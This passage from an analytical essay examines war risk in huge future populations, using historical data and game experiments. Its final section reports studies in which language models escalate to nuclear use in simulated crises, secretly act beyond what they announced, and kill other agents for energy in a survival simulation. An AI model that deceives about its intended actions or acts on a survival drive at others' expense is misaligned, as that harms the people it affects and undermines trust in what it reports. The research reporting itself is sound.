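No country in either war had a billion people, so the last two rows only show what the formula would give if it still held at those sizes. The exponent is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.03. If it is above 1, the share killed would rise with population.

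Other results from the same study cast more doubt on the idea that large societies lose a smaller share of their people. Across 430 conflicts, deaths grew faster than the size of the forces, with an exponent of 1.18. Oka and colleagues think this is probably because wars between large societies destroy the systems that keep civilians alive. About 150,000 fighters took part in the Biafran war in Nigeria, but around a million people died, most of them civilians who starved or fell ill. If forces grow as population^0.86 and deaths as force^1.18, deaths grow as population^1.01, so the share killed hardly changes as population grows.

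The comparison between small societies and states is also uneven because anthropologists counted the fighters in small societies during wars, while many of the states in the data were at peace. When Oka and colleagues compared small societies with states that were at war or had conscription, they found no significant difference in the share of the population that took part. They also found no link between population and deaths in smaller wars fought by the United States and Britain, since those deaths depend on how many soldiers a country sends.

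Even if the 0.82 exponent is right, it applies to the size of each group, not the whole population, so a huge population made up of small groups would lose the protection that size seems to provide. For a trillion people in two equal groups fighting a total war, the formula gives about 2.3 billion deaths. For the same population in 1,000 equal groups, all of them at war, it gives about 7 billion.

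### Distance and shared borders

Between 1939 and 1945 the Soviet Union lost nearly 1% of its people each year, while India lost almost none. In Science News, Pinker attributes the difference mainly to India's distance from the main fighting.

In a 1992 paper, *Dangerous Dyads*, the political scientist Stuart Bremer compared pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. He found that war was roughly 35 times as likely to begin between neighbours as between states that were not neighbours. Being neighbours mattered more than any other condition he examined, including alliances, wealth and democracy.

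The cause is less clear than the size of the effect. Neighbours can reach each other easily, but they also have more to argue about, including the border itself. If reach is the cause, settlements around different stars would be safer than any two countries on Earth until someone built a weapon that could cross the gap. If disputed land is the cause, they would be safer even after that. The two are hard to separate in the record because most states that could easily reach each other also had territory they could both claim.

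Distance also affects how the number of wars should grow with the number of groups. The number of recognised states rose from about two dozen around 1820 to more than 190 by 2003, which raised the number of pairs from under 300 to over 18,000. Yet new wars began at a roughly constant rate. Clauset warns that wars per pair therefore seem to fall even if nothing about war has changed. The constant rate is still mildly reassuring for a future with many independent groups. However, part of the growth in the number of states came from colonies that became independent, and their earlier wars were mostly not between recognised states.

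If only neighbours fight, the number of possible wars grows much more slowly than the total number of pairs. A settlement surrounded by others in three dimensions might have about a dozen close neighbours, however many settlements there were. A million settlements would then form about 6 million neighbouring pairs, out of 500 billion pairs in total. A weapon that worked at any distance would make war possible between any of the 500 billion.

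### Trade and democracy

Torres points out that nothing guarantees trade or democracy among settlements in space. How much this matters depends on whether trade and democracy cause peace on Earth. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal studied militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They found that democracy and trade were each associated with a risk of dispute roughly a third to two-fifths lower. Pairs of states that were well above average on both, and also belonged to many of the same international organisations, were about 70% less likely than a typical pair to have a dispute.

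But most disputes never become wars. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examines Chen's study of how trade affects militarised disputes, using wars as the outcome, and finds no effect of trade.

Wars are so rare that a study may find no effect only because it has too few cases. Suppose trade prevents 30% of wars, so that a group of trading partners that would otherwise have fought 20 wars fights 14. Even if trade had no effect, chance would produce 14 or fewer wars about 10% of the time, so a statistician couldn't rule out that explanation.

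It is also hard to tell whether trade promotes peace or results from it, because companies avoid trading with a country that their own may soon be fighting. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and went to war anyway. Clauset lists research that presents trade as a possible source of conflict.

Democracies have hardly ever fought one another, but until recently there were few of them. If 5% of pairs of countries consisted of two democracies, and 50 wars broke out between pairs at random, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the wars was between democracies. After 1945 there were many more democracies, but most of the powerful ones were allies against the Soviet Union, which gave them another reason not to fight. Erik Gartzke proposed in 2007 that free markets explain the peace between democracies. Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that correcting errors in Gartzke's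 analysis restores the link between democracy and peace. Other political scientists have found that countries are more likely to go to war while they are becoming democratic.

The link between democracy and peace is probably real, though it may have little to do with voting itself. If it exists because wars harm voters, it should also hold for settlements whose members would suffer in a war and could remove their leaders, but not for a trillion digital minds with no say over the companies that own them. The evidence on trade is less applicable, because settlements around different stars might have little to exchange except information.

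### Relatives who met again

Averages over pairs of states are a poor guide to populations that share an ancestor, lose contact and meet again centuries later. The Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, are one well-known case. Polynesian settlers, relatives of the Māori, arrived around 1500 and became a separate people, the Moriori. They numbered no more than about 2,000 and lived mainly by fishing, hunting seals and gathering food. According to Moriori tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku had forbidden killing, and men who quarrelled had to stop fighting at first blood.

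In New Zealand, meanwhile, Māori tribes had got muskets from European traders and were fighting very destructive wars. These wars had driven two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from their land. The two tribes heard from sailors that the Chathams had plenty of food and people who did not fight. In November and December 1835, about 900 of them reached the islands on a European ship.

At a Moriori council, some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders insisted on keeping Nunuku's law, and the council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders attacked anyway. They killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Disease and harsh treatment then killed most of the survivors, and by 1862 only about 100 Moriori were left.

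Bargaining theory gives one explanation for why the Moriori's offer could not have worked. If the invaders had a 98% chance of winning and expected to lose only 3% of what the islands were worth, no share below 95% would have been better for them than war. During more than three centuries apart, the Moriori had adopted a rule against killing, while the invaders had acquired guns. Distance had protected the Moriori until people with a ship wanted their land.

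Other colonies separated from their founders without a war. Canada, Australia and New Zealand gained independence from Britain in stages over many decades, through laws and conferences. Iceland became a sovereign state under the Danish king in 1918 and a republic in 1944. The United States fought Britain for its independence and again in 1812, but the two have been at peace since 1815.

None of these populations lost touch with its founders. A letter from London took three months or more to reach New Zealand in the 1840s, so slow messages alone didn't make separation violent. Each step towards independence was also small, like the gradual concessions in Powell's account of how rivals can avoid war. Britain gave up control of colonies that had little reason to attack it and could keep trading with them.

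Shared ancestry doesn't explain the difference, since the invaders of the Chathams were also related to their victims. Regular contact may be part of the explanation, and so may the balance of power, because attacking Canada would have been hard for Britain, whereas conquering the Chathams was easy. A few cases aren't enough to separate these causes, and people remember the Chathams partly because the outcome was so terrible. Settlers who separated peacefully were also not peaceful towards everyone. In New Zealand, colonists and British troops fought Māori for much of the time that the colony was gaining self-government.

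### Minds that can be copied and worlds light-years apart

Everyone in the record could expect to live less than about a century, which makes a small yearly risk easy to ignore. In 2025 organised violence killed about one person in 34,000. If that risk never changed, someone who didn't age would have an even chance of being killed this way within about 23,000 years. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance in any century of at least one war as deadly in battle as the Second World War. At that rate, someone who lived for 1,000 years would almost certainly see one. Minds that hoped to live for a million years would need a more reliable peace than one that seems good to people today.

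History can't show whether very long-lived minds would be more careful about going to war. They would have more years to lose, but they might also keep the same leaders and grudges for thousands of years, whereas people who start feuds on Earth eventually die.

If an attack destroys a billion machines running digital minds and engineers restore every mind from a backup, the death toll would be zero. Backups would also narrow the bargaining range by reducing the losses from war. Armies might grow in full proportion to population, because copying one trained soldier avoids much of the work of training others. Oka and colleagues' explanation for high civilian deaths may apply more strongly to digital minds without backups than to humans, because such minds depend entirely on working machines.

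Light delay probably matters most for the heavy tail, because the largest wars in history became so deadly partly by spreading from one country to the next. In 1914 alliances brought most of Europe's great powers into the war within about a week. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a war today could reach everyone.

The distance between stars could bring back the ancient limit. Suppose a trillion people live around 1,000 stars, a billion at each, and no war can spread from one star to another. With Clauset's exponent, the average war above 7,061 deaths would kill about one twenty-sixth as many people as it would if wars could spread among all trillion. Light delay alone wouldn't stop wars from spreading, because allies could still be bound to join a war when news of it arrived years later. No alliance has ever had to wait years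 to learn that a war had begun, so nobody knows whether such promises would hold.

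## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Researchers can set up a conflict as a small game and change one condition while keeping the rest the same, whereas historians can't replay 1914 with a weaker Russia. Political scientists and economists have paid students to play such games, and in recent years researchers have also had language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, play them. These models are the closest thing to a population of digital minds that anyone can test today.

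### Facing a rival that is about to grow stronger

In bargaining theory, a declining group may attack because it can't trust its rival to stay generous after growing stronger. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this on 72 students. In each round, one student proposed how to divide a dollar. If the other refused, they fought. Each paid 20 cents, and a computer drew a winner, who took the whole dollar in that round and all later ones. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on, so the other student had the advantage only in the first round.

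In half of the sessions, each game had a 70% chance of continuing after every round. A student who fought at once could expect about $2.13. Peace was worth at most $1.56, even if the proposer gave away the whole first dollar, because later offers would be much worse. In the other sessions, the chance of continuing was 30% and fighting was worth only 80 cents, so a student did better by accepting any first offer of at least 73 cents.

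The students went through the series of games twice. The first time, they refused 54% of opening offers in the long games and 55% in the short ones. The second time, they refused 63% in the long games and 51% in the short ones, a gap that could still be due to chance. The gap was much clearer among offers of at least 70 cents, of which they refused 61% in the long games and 35% in the short ones.

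Experience therefore brought people's behavior closer to the theory, but it was still far off. The theory predicts that people would refuse every offer in the long games and none in the short ones. Some of the fighting in the short games probably happened because offers were too stingy. They averaged 63 cents, 10 cents less than the theory requires.

Tingley varied the length of the game but not the size of the shift in power, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that such shifts cause attacks. It suggests that people are more likely to fight over a coming shift when they expect to live with it for longer. If so, minds that hope to live for a million years might be more likely to fight over such shifts than people are.

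### When a long future makes fighting pay

Fighting can also be worthwhile when neither side is rising, because the winner no longer has to arm against the loser. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, had another 72 students play a game built around this motive. Two students shared a prize of 100 points a round, and each paid a fee of 30, which represented the cost of arms. If both chose "split", each kept 20 points in every round. If either chose "flip", they fought, which destroyed 30 points in the first round only. A coin toss decided the winner, who got the full 100 points in every later round with no more fees, while the loser got nothing more.

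| Chance of another round after each one | Average payoff from splitting | Average payoff from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

More pairs fought than the individual choices might suggest, because one student could start a fight alone.

Students who fought in the one-round game lost an average of 15 points, worth less than 40 cents, so some may have fought because they enjoyed the gamble. In the longer games, fighting was the profitable choice, and most students chose it. The instructions never mentioned war, so the experiment shows how people respond to the payoffs of war but not to the thought of killing.

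Fighting was profitable mainly because peace was so expensive, with the two fees taking 60% of the prize. Countries spent about 2.5% of their output on their armed forces in 2007, according to McBride and Skaperdas. If arms took only that share in their game, their formula implies that fighting would be profitable only when the chance of another round was above 92%, instead of 33%. Populations that expected to last for millions of years would easily pass that threshold, but permanent damage could still deter them from fighting. In the game with a 75% chance of another round, splitting would have been the better choice if a fight had permanently destroyed more than 45% of the prize.

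A long future can also make people more peaceful. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden, 2014) describes an experiment in which players could produce resources or take them from others. Those who met repeatedly put much less effort into taking, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after heavy fighting at the start. To reach peace, players had to leave themselves open to attack and give up the chance to seize what a defeated opponent owned.

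The results probably differ because, in the other two experiments, one fight decided who owned everything from then on, and the loser could never retaliate. Players who will meet again can punish an attack or return a favour. A long future should therefore do more for peace among scattered habitats that could survive a war than among planets that one strike could destroy.

Long-lived digital minds might also remember every past quarrel. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many earlier rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma a language model could see before it chose. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one earlier round but only 25% of the time when it could see 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however many rounds they could see. Longer memory clearly can reduce cooperation, but an effect in one model out of four is little basis for a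 general rule.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

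Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games. Gemini used them in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when it was losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

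These results look very bad for deterrence, but a language model loses nothing when it destroys a simulated city. Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Models may also be more aggressive than people in the same game. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which older models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. One possible reason is that models learn from novels and strategy books, where nuclear war is much more common than in history.

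Claude's announcements were least reliable around the threshold for using nuclear weapons, where they mattered most. It went further than it had announced in 70% of those moves, whereas it did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves. Fearon's theory predicts that rivals will learn little from announcements when bluffing carries no penalty. Opponents had records of Claude's earlier moves but still failed to adapt.

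GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated, but won six of the eight games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A losing player has little reason to wait if the result will soon be final, and a declining power is in a similar position. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure the deadlines alone caused the change.

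Some storylines involved a rising power and a declining one. In all of these games, models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. However, the storyline included a warning to the rising side that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may only have been responding to that warning. A better test would be to run the same crisis with and without a shift in power and count the attacks in each version.

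Each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 first used them on the sixth turn but played all 40. Hanson expects copies of one person to trust each other more than they trust outsiders, but these copies led rival countries with conflicting goals, and being identical did not keep them at peace.

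### Agents that are running out of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested how language models behave when resources are scarce by having them control simulated agents on a grid. Each agent used energy at every step and died when it ran out. It could look for food, reproduce, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions listed these actions but set no goal.

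In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Killing the other agent could roughly double an agent's remaining time but could not save it. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test with one sentence added to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
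| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five that never attacked, gave energy away in 83% of trials with the original instructions.

All of these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, and the variation in how often agents shared also fits six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and then in one of six. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

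GPT-4o's aggression mostly disappeared when the instructions described a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this points to a real survival instinct, but the model may instead be continuing whatever kind of story its instructions begin. They also say larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

The test is weak evidence that scarcity raises attacks, because no pair of agents faced the same situation with plenty of food. In a separate simulation with food and up to 60 agents, the GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked only occasionally. This is consistent with scarcity raising attacks, but the two set-ups differed in many other ways. Five of the eight models didn't attack even when starving, so scarcity alone wasn't enough to make them fight.

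In another of the study's experiments, agents running GPT-4o mini had plenty of food and no way to attack or share. They multiplied exponentially for 200 steps, although nobody had told them to reproduce. Hanson's models assume such growth, but these agents could do little besides reproduce. When Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone, three models always obeyed, while four did so only a third of the time. An army of digital minds might therefore be much more or much less willing to die than a human army, depending on which model its owner had copied.

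### Agents that read each other's programs

In theory, players that can read each other's code can cooperate without fear of betrayal, but they first have to understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed twelve language models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

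The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct in up to 88% of cases, and still in 84% when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code. A power that read its neighbours' programs with 88% accuracy would misjudge about 120 out of every 1,000. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. This is a problem for Oesterheld's simulating program, which depends on a random choice to stop the chain of simulations.

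Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten times, and agents could read their opponent's last program before rewriting their own. Some agents had instructions to score as highly as possible, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Only the last group put feints in their programs, but these agents didn't score much higher than their opponents. The honest agents often added countermeasures to protect themselves.

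This is encouraging because it suggests that deception is a poor strategy when opponents can read the code. It doesn't show that readable code raises cooperation, which would require comparing these agents with ones that can't see each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues came closer to that comparison and found that simpler programs cooperated more when they received more information. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which agents that learned by trial and error did not settle into cooperation even though they were transparent to each other.

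The agents in these games also revealed much less than a digital mind would have to. They exchanged short programs they had written, not the neural networks that wrote them. The programs were easier to read than the networks, and the agents could write different ones for the next game.

### From small games to very large populations

Language models may be poor substitutes for people in experiments, even though they learn from human writing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with the results of earlier experiments on people. People cooperate in about 20% to 50% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but each model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. When people divide money with someone who can reject the offer, they offer 40% on average, and only one model came close to that.

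The student experiments are therefore a better guide to minds copied from human brains, at least until someone edits those minds. For minds built as software, the most useful finding may be how much the models differ. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations differ in how much they cooperate. Newer models have already replaced most of those in the energy experiment, and the older models' attack rates are weak evidence of how the newer ones would behave.

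The results are hard to generalise because they are sensitive to wording, but that sensitivity could also matter for peace. If one added sentence really did reduce GPT-4o's attacks from five in six to one in six, whoever wrote the instructions for a billion copies could make nearly all of them more peaceful at once, or more warlike. A human government has to persuade its soldiers individually, and many of them will disagree.

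Most of these games had two players, and the largest simulation had 60 agents. A two-player game has no allies to join a war and no witnesses to punish an attack, so it can't show how a conflict would spread.

Small experiments also miss rare behaviour that would matter in a large population. A model that attacked in 39% of meetings would have about a 5% chance of not attacking in six trials. To be 95% confident that a model attacks in fewer than one meeting in 1,000, an experimenter would have to watch about 3,000 meetings and see no attacks. At a rate of one in 1,000, a million pairs of neighbours that each met once would still produce about 1,000 attacks.
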